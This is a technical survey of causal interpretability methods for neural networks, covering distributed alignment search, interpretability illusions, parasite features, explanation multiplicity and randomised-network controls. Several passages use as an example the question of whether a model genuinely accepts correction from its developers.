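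Requiring an alignment to predict behaviour on new inputs also means deciding which new inputs matter. Suppose a search finds a variable for whether a request comes from someone entitled to correct the model. If the test requests mention the same people and organisations as the training requests, the map may pass because it has learned a separate answer for each one. A better test would use new people and organisations, and then new kinds of correction, such as shutdown if the search used only retraining requests. An alignment that passed with new names but failed on shutdown requests would support a claim about how the model handles retraining, but not a claim that it values oversight.

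## Can a direction pass the test without being part of the model's computation?

The searches that succeeded on untrained networks used flexible non-linear maps. Most researchers allow only rotations, which are far less flexible, but a search over rotations can still find a misleading direction. A swap along a single direction measures how much the source and base activations differ along it, then adds that difference to the base activation. This change may affect later layers even if they don't use the difference that the swap measured.

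### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They start from the formula that DAS uses for a swap, with a single direction v of length one:

h′ = h_b + (vᵀh_s − vᵀh_b) v

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the input has some property and −1 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every input, although if it were positive, later layers would push the output towards "yes", and if it were negative, towards "no". Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

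If the source is (1, 0), the base is (−1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2, the projections onto v are 0.71 and −0.71, which differ by 1.41. Adding 1.41 × v, which is (1, 1), to the base gives (0, 1), and the output moves towards "yes". If the source and base trade places, the result is (0, −1), and the output moves towards "no". The output follows the source in both cases, as if v held the property. But swapping either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, because later layers ignore the first coordinate and the second is 0 on both inputs.

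The effect is strongest when v lies halfway between the two directions, as it does here. If v is at an angle α from the disconnected direction, the swap changes the dormant coordinate by cos α × sin α times the difference between the inputs, which is at most half that difference. Here the inputs differ by 2, so the dormant coordinate changes by 1.

The same thing can happen in a network that performs a task. Makelov and colleagues construct one that copies its input x. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5 turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output matches the copying algorithm's prediction for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 1, even though the swap doesn't change the third unit, which is the only one that normally carries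 x to the output.

### Names in GPT-2 Small

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the activation at each word separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix compresses their activations into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations therefore have no effect on anything later, so many directions are disconnected.

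Makelov and colleagues studied indirect object identification, the naming task from the Pythia experiments. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

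The researchers used DAS to look in two places for one direction that holds the order of the names. They looked first among the neurons of this MLP and then in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested each direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. Besides IIA, they measured the percentage by which a swap reduces the model's average preference for the right name over the other one. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone, and a larger one means it has reversed.

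| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the original preference. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. Every direction in the stream affects some later component, so the researchers counted a direction as disconnected in this comparison if the three main heads that pick the name do not respond to it. The direction from DAS was also close to the one to which those heads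 respond most strongly, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with typically about 0.03 for two random directions.

In another check, they ran DAS on the neurons of a version of the MLP with random weights. They took the change that each swap caused in this version's output and added it to the real MLP's output. The search found a direction with an even larger effect than before, so the effect seems to depend more on the MLP's position in the network than on anything it has learned.

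Makelov and colleagues expect directions that pass the test without being part of the model's computation in any MLP between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and a later one that reads it. The MLP's neurons take the stream as input, so their activations also vary with the feature, partly along disconnected directions, which don't affect the MLP's output. The output matrix can write along any direction of the stream, including the one the later component reads. DAS can therefore find a passing direction by combining a disconnected direction that varies with the feature and another that affects what the later component reads.

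### Editing facts

The pattern was stronger when GPT-2-XL recalled facts. With "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the base and "The Colosseum is in" as the source, a successful swap makes the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris". DAS found directions in MLPs that changed such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part, and swapping all of the MLP's neurons did almost nothing.

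These findings also bear on ROME, a method that replaces a fact by editing an MLP's output matrix W:

W′ = W + abᵀ

For an activation h, the edit adds (bᵀh)a to the MLP's output. The vector b makes the addition large when the prompt is about the chosen subject, and a pushes the model towards the new answer. Makelov and colleagues show that a slightly more general intervention along one direction closely approximates this edit in layers 20 to 35. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated almost all of its effect, with every score falling below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model assigns the new answer a probability of 1.

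This would explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found earlier that ROME also works in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The unusual route does not matter to someone who only wants to change the answer, but a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the original fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions are common but reject the label "illusion". Activations vary from input to input along many directions, and there is no reason to expect all this variation to be perpendicular to the directions that have no effect on later layers. A genuine representation can therefore have a disconnected part, and removing that part can take away much of a swap's effect.

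They demonstrate this on the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier of x. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the whole direction gives 5, but swapping along only the part that affects the output gives 1.8. The output changes by 0.8 instead of 4, which is 20% of the original change, so the genuine direction looks illusory.

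The 20% figure holds only if the remaining part is left at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it to length one would make the loss larger, but the swap formula then gives an output of 5 again. Their objection still holds, because the test also fails to detect the illusory direction. The network has a single output, so every direction that affects it has the same remaining part after rescaling, and the illusory direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one.

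Neither of the two directions in this network is clearly more genuine than the other. Makelov and colleagues point out that, after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the illusory direction becomes the coordinate that copies the input to the output, and the other two coordinates are disconnected and dormant. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways.

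The MLP in GPT-2 Small could likewise contain two signals that normally cancel. In the two-coordinate example, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both encode the property and change the output by equal amounts in opposite directions. A swap along one of them changes only that signal, so the two no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is an unlikely description of the MLP, because nearly every MLP on such a path would need a pair of cancelling signals. The experiment with random weights supports their view, because such a pair is not evidence of a learned mechanism if an MLP that has learned nothing also contains one.

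They also prefer explanations that keep MLPs and the residual stream separate, since researchers have found that different components do different things. In a real model, the rotation that makes the illusory direction look genuine in the copying network would have to mix these components. The preference is reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about which units matter, which the swaps don't test.

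Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 Small weak. The model answers correctly about 91% of the time, and they interpret an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components share the signal, so one component rarely changes the answer by itself, but three with effects this large would reliably change it. That makes the effect worth explaining, but a researcher who required a high IIA would still have rejected the MLP direction. The swaps between facts are stronger evidence because they did change answers.

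The same search, restricted to rotations, found both the good and the bad directions in these experiments, and the difference came from the location searched. At a given word, everything that earlier layers have computed passes through the residual stream, so information cannot bypass a swap there, though it can bypass one in an MLP. Running DAS on the residual stream, as in the study of Alpaca's price comparisons, avoids this particular problem.

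### Activations that no input produces

In the two-coordinate example, the swap produces the activation (0, 1), which never occurs in an ordinary run. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions create such activations and when this matters.

Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that some swap will leave the region that natural activations fill unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Rotating the coordinates does not help here, because a disc has the same shape from every angle.

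They then measured divergence for three methods in real models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping with Boundless DAS in the Alpaca study. They used the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, altered activations were farther from natural ones than the baseline distance among natural activations. They stress that this shows only that divergence occurs, and that the methods and their conclusions may still be sound.

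A divergence is harmless to the next step of the computation if that step ignores it. When a layer multiplies its activation h by a matrix W, any change u for which Wu = 0 leaves the result the same:

W(h + u) = Wh + Wu = Wh

Grant and colleagues extend this idea to everything that follows a layer. They call a change behaviourally null if adding it to any activation in a given set leaves the final output the same. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, raising the coordinate from 1 to 3 doesn't affect the output, even if 3 never occurs naturally. Such a change may still matter for a claim about an intermediate step, so whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim.

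The swap from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) changes both coordinates. The change from −1 to 0 in the first is harmless because later layers ignore it. The harmful change is from 0 to 1 in the second, which activates a hidden pathway that produces the predicted answer for a reason unrelated to the model's ordinary computation. Grant and colleagues also warn that a divergent activation can change the model's behaviour in ways that the experiment does not check.

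Grant and colleagues add a term, the counterfactual latent loss, to the loss that DAS minimises. It keeps the activations that result from swaps closer to natural ones. In the setup of the Alpaca study, it reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In artificial tasks, a version that applies only to the directions matched to variables improved the results of swaps on unfamiliar inputs. Grant and colleagues call the method an initial step.

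Two alignments can have the same IIA but different amounts of divergence, so IIA does not measure how far a rotation pushes activations from their natural range. But zero divergence is the wrong goal for some algorithms. If a layer holds both the last digits and the carry, even a perfect swap that sets the carry to zero in 27 + 64 must create an activation that no addition problem produces. Divergence is therefore a reason to examine an alignment more closely, but it does not show that the alignment is wrong.

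### Parasite features

The illusion in GPT-2 Small depended on one direction that later layers don't use and another along which activations barely vary. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that an illusion can occur without either. For example, a model may use a subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she" and the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are". A search can find a direction that links the two, so that swapping gender changes the verb, even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

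A discriminative direction separates inputs by a property, with projections onto it above some value c for inputs that have the property and below −c for inputs that don't. A steering direction controls an aspect of the output. If the projection onto it is above a threshold t, the model answers as the algorithm would if the property were true, and if the projection is below −t, the model answers as the algorithm would if the property were false. An alignment is parasitic if it uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction that the model handles independently.

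A rotation has to read and write along the same directions. An invertible linear map, which can also stretch and skew the activations, can read along a direction r and write along a different direction w:

h′ = h_b + (rᵀh_s − rᵀh_b) w

If the discriminative and steering directions are perpendicular, the proof sets r to the discriminative direction and w to the discriminative direction plus λ times the steering direction. The number λ determines how strongly a difference in the property affects the output, and it can be as large as necessary.

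A simplified layer for two-digit addition might have two coordinates. The first is 1 if the last digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't. The second is 0 on every problem, but a value above 1.5 would add ten to the answer and a value below −1.5 would subtract ten. The base 27 + 64 is at (1, 0) and the source 18 + 11 is at (−1, 0). With λ = 1, w is (1, 1), and the swap gives (1, 0) − 2 × (1, 1) = (−1, −2). The answer falls from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts.

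The reverse swap gives (1, 2) and raises 29 to 39, which is also correct. If both problems carry, or neither does, the swap changes nothing. So the carry variable passes every swap, even if the model never uses the first coordinate to compute the answer. A rotation would fail in this example because it can move the second coordinate by at most 1, half the difference of 2, which is not enough to cross 1.5.

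Real inputs with the same property do not all have the same projection. The map amplifies these small differences too, so λ must not be too large. For perpendicular directions, the theorem requires a λ with

(m + t) / 2c < λ < g / s

Here m is the largest distance from zero along the steering direction in ordinary runs, g is the smallest distance from a threshold, and s is the spread along the discriminative direction among inputs of the same kind. The lower limit on λ ensures that a swap between inputs of different kinds passes the threshold, and the upper limit keeps a swap between inputs of the same kind from passing it. If the first coordinate in the example varies between 0.9 and 1.1 on one side and between −0.9 and −1.1 on the other, any λ between about 0.83 and 7.5 satisfies both limits.

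The theorem's conclusion is that the network and the algorithm agree on every swap. This agreement also requires the network to solve the task without intervention, because using an input as its own source changes nothing.

A second theorem covers rotations. A rotation cannot amplify a difference, so the theorem requires the inputs to be far enough apart already, with c > m + t. It also requires the spreads along the two directions to add up to less than 2g. These conditions guarantee that a parasitic rotation exists, but one may exist without them. Rotations are therefore safer than general linear maps, but the theory does not guarantee that a particular rotation is genuine.

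### Making verbs agree with gender

Sutter and colleagues tested the theory with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The swap replaces one of these two coordinates.

In the first task, Pythia-1B reads phrases such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". The invented rule calls for "is" after a man and "are" after a woman. The model does not follow this rule, and every subject in the test is singular. The researchers still found alignments in which swapping gender strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs on new pairs. Rotations also had some effect in Pythia, but less consistently.

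The experiment does not show a perfect match with the invented algorithm. That algorithm predicts a plural verb whenever the source has a female subject, even if the base does too, but the researchers trained the search to leave the output unchanged when the genders were the same. The experiment still shows that a search can make gender control the verb, which is enough to cast doubt on a conclusion based only on that control.

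In two other models, Sutter and colleagues measured how much a swap raised the log odds of the intended verb over the other. A score of 2.5 means the odds were multiplied by about 12. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the more flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2-medium, the scores were 2.46 and 2.53, so the rotation did at least as well. The researchers leave open whether these rotations are parasitic, but it is hard to see what genuine mechanism the rotations could have captured, since English verbs do not agree with gender.

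### The carry in Llama

Nobody would seriously propose that invented rule, so its success is unlikely to mislead anyone. A success with the carry could mislead more easily, because the *MIB* benchmark includes the carry as a plausible variable. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of the two-digit problems correctly, but Mueller and colleagues could not locate the carry with rotations. The slightly more flexible map located it. Without further checks, readers would naturally have concluded that Llama represents the carry in a way that a rotation cannot isolate.

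To test this conclusion, Sutter and colleagues kept the distinction between problems with and without a carry, but required a swap to raise or lower the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The search succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. No sensible addition algorithm would add 3 to the answer when the last digits produce a carry, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses a carry variable at that location.

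The researchers also removed the two-dimensional subspace that the search had found in layer 20. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after removing random two-dimensional subspaces. If the model needed this subspace to compute the carry, removing it should have caused many errors, since 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits produce a carry. But other parts of a language model sometimes compensate for a removed part, so the small drop does not prove that the model does not use the subspace.

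One possible explanation is that the model has already done the addition by layer 20. Feucht and colleagues traced the sums in the same model's month calculations to neurons in layer 18. If so, one direction in layer 20 could still record whether there was a carry, while another could shift the finished answer. Sutter and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also note that finding a parasite feature does not rule out a genuine carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

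### A map of what each position does

The flexible part of the map has only two dimensions, so the researchers could chart its effects in what they call an intervention landscape. They chose points across the plane, moved a random test input to each point, and recorded how the output changed. They then marked where the inputs lie in ordinary runs.

For a genuine variable, the inputs already lie in the regions that produce their outputs. The researchers confirmed this with ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia. Phrases with singular subjects lay in the region that favours singular verbs, and phrases with plural subjects in the region that favours plural verbs.

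In the landscapes for gender and the carry, by contrast, both kinds of input lay in a middle region where the output did not change. The two kinds of input were separated along one diagonal, and the regions where the output changed were separated along the other. The simplified addition layer has the same structure. Its inputs are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the answer changes only far above or below them.

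This picture helps answer the objection that such directions are just facts about a network's geometry. The alignment correctly describes what happens after a swap, but without a swap, the inputs' positions along the direction don't produce the difference in output that the variable is supposed to explain.

The diagnosis still requires judgement, because Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a link between directions that operate independently but give no complete formal test of independence. Gender and verb number are unrelated in English, so that case is fairly clear. But a carry should change an answer by ten, so the diagnosis there depends on the landscape, the swaps with other numbers and the removal experiment together.

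Testing on new words exposed the flexible map in an untrained Pythia model, but it does not always reveal the problem. Another experiment had Llama classify the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." The search connected the topic of the noun, entertainment or food, with positive or negative sentiment. On nouns and adjectives not used in the search, swapping the topic made the intended sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other. A trained model already groups new nouns by topic, so the false connection carries over to them.

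A model that accepts correction might similarly have one direction that distinguishes developers from strangers and another that makes acceptance more likely. A search could connect the two even if the model would accept the same request from anyone. Swapping "developer" for "stranger" in the model's activations would then turn acceptance into refusal, as the hypothesis predicts, even with new names. Limiting the search to rotations would make this less likely, but the result from GPT-2-medium suggests it could still happen. An intervention landscape could expose the false connection, because requests from developers and strangers would lie in the same region, where the model accepts both.

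## What if several algorithms fit the same network?

A researcher who reports that a network runs a certain algorithm usually means that it runs that algorithm and not another. An interchange experiment supports this claim only if rival algorithms fail the same test. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same criteria. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

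### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a program to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Such a network might compute "at least one input is true" and "the inputs are not both true" and output true if both hold, or it might compute "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and output true if either holds.

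The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they deleted neurons and connections and ran what remained as a separate network. They called every remainder that still gave the right answers a circuit, and tried to label each of its neurons with a logical operation that fitted the neuron's activations. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values, accepting a placement only if the IIA was 1.

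The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas in this network, and both passed, in a total of 159 placements.

The 159 placements are more relevant to interchange interventions than the circuit figures are, because the tests for circuits and their labels don't swap activations between inputs. A circuit only has to work alone, and its labels only have to fit. The algorithm-first counts are also usually lower than in this example. Among networks of the same size trained on one logical operation, an average of 2.7 algorithms passed, in about ten placements. Even so, when the researchers varied the width of the hidden layers, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

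Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four operations. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not search the earlier layers, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

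### Harmless and harmful multiplicity

Some of these explanations differ only in notation. In another XOR network, four of 56 formulas passed. One amounts to "at least one, and not both" and another to "neither both nor none". These two formulas use the same neurons for their variables and differ only in which activations count as "true".

Other explanations describe the same process in more or less detail. A network that compares two pairs of objects must compare the left pair, so in the original DAS study, a description with both comparisons and a description with only the left one could both score almost perfectly. The second description leaves out a variable but doesn't contradict the first.

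Having several explanations is a problem when they predict different behaviour in situations the researcher has not tested. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined whether circuits that look different also behave differently. They used five Pythia models and a copying task, in which the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with D. They searched for circuits separately with tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and with a mixed sample. Three searches for each of these five conditions in each model produced 75 circuits.

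Circuits from different bands had different connections, but connections found with one band generally also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions confirmed that activations from one band could replace those from another. Even within one band, repeated searches gave different circuits, so a difference in structure is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

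To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to switch between two rules depending on a cue: copy the token that had followed the same item earlier in the prompt, or ignore the prompt and use memorised pairs. This time the circuits differed in what they did as well as in structure. The two rules are also an example of harmful multiplicity, because if every test prompt contained only memorised pairs, both rules would give the same answers and the researcher couldn't predict what the model would do with a new pair.

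The reassuring result for the copying task does not always hold. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits it measured were not functionally interchangeable.

### Different algorithms on different inputs

Several algorithms can also each partly fit a network, because each is right for some inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They used DAS to look in each layer for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the full sum.

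They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum by layer 11. Between those layers, the separate numbers and the sums of pairs had intermediate scores, and X + Y scored highest among the pairs. Such scores are hard to interpret, because if 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right or it might be a misleading account of the whole network.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore build a combined causal model, which assigns each input to one of several algorithms. For example, a network might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, and add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6. The remaining inputs go to a trivial algorithm that computes the full sum in one step. Its only intermediate variable is the answer, so it fits perfectly but does not show which steps the network takes.

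They measure how much a combined model explains by its strength:

Strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm / all inputs)

They measure its accuracy by IIA. To assign the inputs, they score each pair of inputs under each algorithm. Each input serves once as the base, and the pair scores 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether neither, one or both swaps succeed. For each algorithm, they then build a set by adding inputs in order of total score while the average stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest set to its algorithm and repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs.

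In layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single algorithms at thresholds of 0.9 and above. The researchers then trained GPT-2 Small on logical expressions such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The model could evaluate the bracket first, or move the outer "not" inside and evaluate "X or not Y". In layer 10, one combination covered 75% of the 64 possible inputs with an IIA of 1, and another covered 88%. The single algorithms in these combinations each covered at most about half of the inputs.

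At an IIA threshold of 0.8, each algorithm in the logic task covered all the inputs on its own. A researcher who accepted that threshold could therefore have reported any of them as the algorithm in layer 10.

To build a combined model, Pîslar and colleagues use the results of the swaps to assign each input to an algorithm. They do this for every possible input, so none are left for testing the combined model. The result is a list of inputs for each algorithm rather than a rule such as "when X is at most 3". A language model has far too many possible inputs to list, so a researcher would need such a rule to predict which algorithm the model will use on a new input.

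### Causes that interventions miss

Redundancy can make the right algorithm fail an intervention test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. If we tested this by removing one rock at a time, the bottle would still break each time, and we would conclude that neither rock broke it.

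Suppose two units in a network both record whether an input has some property, and the output is "yes" if either unit is on. Half of the inputs have the property. If the researcher replaces only one unit's value with its value on a source input, a source with the property turns a "no" into "yes", as the algorithm predicts. But a source without the property can't turn a "yes" into "no", because the other unit is still on. The IIA is 0.75 for either unit alone and 1 for both together, so a search that tested one unit at a time would miss the perfect match.

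The example also shows how redundancy produces several circuits. Either unit is enough for the right answer, so a circuit-first search would accept a circuit with only the first unit and another with only the second, though neither would describe everything the network does.

Testing components one at a time can also miss backups. In the naming task, GPT-2 Small has attention heads that contribute little while the main heads work, but take over when a researcher disables the main heads. Removing only a backup head changes almost nothing. Mueller suggests that backups may be easier to find than causes that act at the same time, because a researcher can disable the components already found and check whether others then affect the output. He recommends testing combinations of components, and adding a signal where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. In the two-unit network,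 adding the signal reveals an effect that removing it would miss.

Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that backup components were well documented in language models, but that nobody had yet shown fully redundant causes acting at the same time. Components that do similar work usually have additive effects, so each one's effect can be measured. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain neuron groups in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative groups of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from other inputs.

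An experiment that measures only the final output can miss intermediate steps too. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder causes the ducking, and the ducking causes the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, changing one part of a network may leave the output the same, even though that part affects a second part, which affects the output.

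This happened in a study of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. The researchers found a feature that promotes the next item, but not the earlier features that activate it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the final answer, and found a chain from individual numbers to lists of numbers to increasing sequences. His result supports Erik's proposal to check every step of an algorithm. But including every local effect would make the explanation too long to understand, so the researcher still has to choose which steps to keep.

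### What makes a causal claim testable?

All of these tests assume that we know when someone has set a variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that this assumption can make a claim impossible to refute. Suppose Sofia claims that A causes B, so an intervention on B should leave A unchanged. Omar changes B, and A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have also intervened on A. If she accepts an experiment as an intervention on B alone only when A stays the same, no result can count against her claim.

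Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable requirements lead to this circularity:

- If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the researcher considers.
- An action that creates dependencies the model rules out does not count as an intervention.

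If a rule meets all four requirements, it counts an action that changes anything as an intervention exactly when the model predicts the action's effects correctly. Every causal model that fits the passive observations would then pass every experiment. To make a testable claim, a researcher has to give up at least one of the requirements.

In a simplified example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and heart disease is a score that averages 2 × LDL − HDL. A model that uses only the total predicts that raising it by one unit raises the score by 0.5. But raising LDL by one unit raises the score by 2, while raising HDL by one unit lowers it by 1. The model is wrong if both actions count as raising total cholesterol. If only actions with the predicted effect count, no experiment can refute it.

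Jørgensen and colleagues consider neural networks an exception, because a network is itself a causal model and it is clear what setting a neuron means. The ambiguity returns when the claim is about an algorithm, because many changes to the activations could count as setting the carry to zero. DAS selects one whose effects match the algorithm's predictions, much as Sofia selects experiments. With unrestricted alignment maps, a suitable change exists for almost any algorithm. Researchers can avoid this circularity by limiting the maps, fixing the alignment, and then counting failures on new swaps against the algorithm.

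Claims about a model's character are ambiguous in another way. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback or on a written set of principles. There is no agreed way to decide whether both count as the same intervention on honesty.

### Do explanations need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation of a network need not be unique. On this view, an explanation only has to predict what the network does or help people control it, and several explanations may do so. Physicists, for instance, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

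The reply works for the two XOR formulas that differ only in notation. It is weaker for two algorithms with perfect IIA, because they agree with the network only on the sample of swaps tested, whereas the two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment. If both algorithms pass the same swaps at the same location, they must predict the same outputs for those swaps, so they can disagree only about other inputs, other locations or what the variable contains.

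Further experiments can often settle such disagreements. In Llama's month calculations, the subspace that DAS found could be described as holding either "February" or "14". Feucht and colleagues then copied its contents into an addition problem and found that it held the sum, 14, which the model uses in both tasks. They would have missed this shared use if they had accepted both descriptions.

Choosing the simplest explanation is a less reliable way to decide. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether an algorithm should be rejected for using one extra neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and checking it with several kinds of test. They also think there may be no realistic set of criteria that always leaves a single explanation.

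Requiring a unique explanation is generally too strict, but a researcher who accepts several should state the inputs and interventions for which they make the same predictions. Two explanations of why a model accepts correction might both predict its answers to familiar requests, yet make different predictions about a request that would conflict with its other goals. That difference matters to a developer who has to decide whether to rely on the model in that situation.

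## Which controls should accompany a claim that a model implements a variable?

A high IIA can reflect how the network works, but it can also come from the power of the search or from swaps that many explanations would pass. No single control separates these cases. Testing on new names exposed the reversible map that fitted an untrained Pythia model, for example, but new words did not expose the false link between topic and sentiment in Llama. A researcher therefore needs several controls:

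| Control | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| The same search on an untrained network | The search creates the agreement by itself |
| Arbitrary target variables | The search can link almost any distinction to almost any output |
| Rival algorithms | The swaps fit several explanations equally well |
| Test inputs of a new kind | The alignment works only for the inputs used in the search |
| Checks on other variables | The subspace holds more than the variable |
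| The simplest alignment map that works | The map does part of the computation |
| Distance from natural activations | The swap uses a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive |
| Removal of the subspace | The model does not need the subspace |

Before running any controls, the researcher has to state the algorithm, the location, the permitted maps, the inputs and the kinds of swap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability, recommends including these choices in every report, because different sets of tests can support different explanations.

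### Untrained networks

In a 2009 experiment, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. An interpretability method produces a similar false positive when it finds an explanation in a network that has learned nothing.

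The proposed remedy is to repeat the entire analysis on B networks that have the same architecture but random weights, and to compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

A small p means that randomised networks rarely match the trained network's score. If none of 20 randomised networks does, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The score can be IIA, although the paper's experiments use probes.

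In one experiment, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer gave results statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers gave results distinguishable from those of the randomised copies. Much of the information is already present in the vectors that represent individual words, and it remains after those vectors pass through random layers.

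The researcher also has to decide which weights to randomise. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The randomised models kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the later layers. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the random layers reduced this to about 38%. Probes on the final trained layers did clearly better than probes on the random ones, so the later layers had learned something about location that the word vectors did not supply.

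*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many such controls take little compute. Controls for DAS take more, because every randomised network needs its own search. In the PLOT study, searching every layer of Gemma-2-2B took 510 minutes, so 20 repeats would take about a week. Testing only the layer named in the claim would be much faster. A random rotation, the baseline in the Alpaca study, needs no search, but it only shows that the learned directions beat arbitrary ones. It can't show whether a search would have found equally good directions in an untrained network.

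If the trained network scores higher than every randomised network, then training made the search easier. The network may still not have learned the proposed algorithm, because training also groups similar words together, which can help a search for a false variable succeed.

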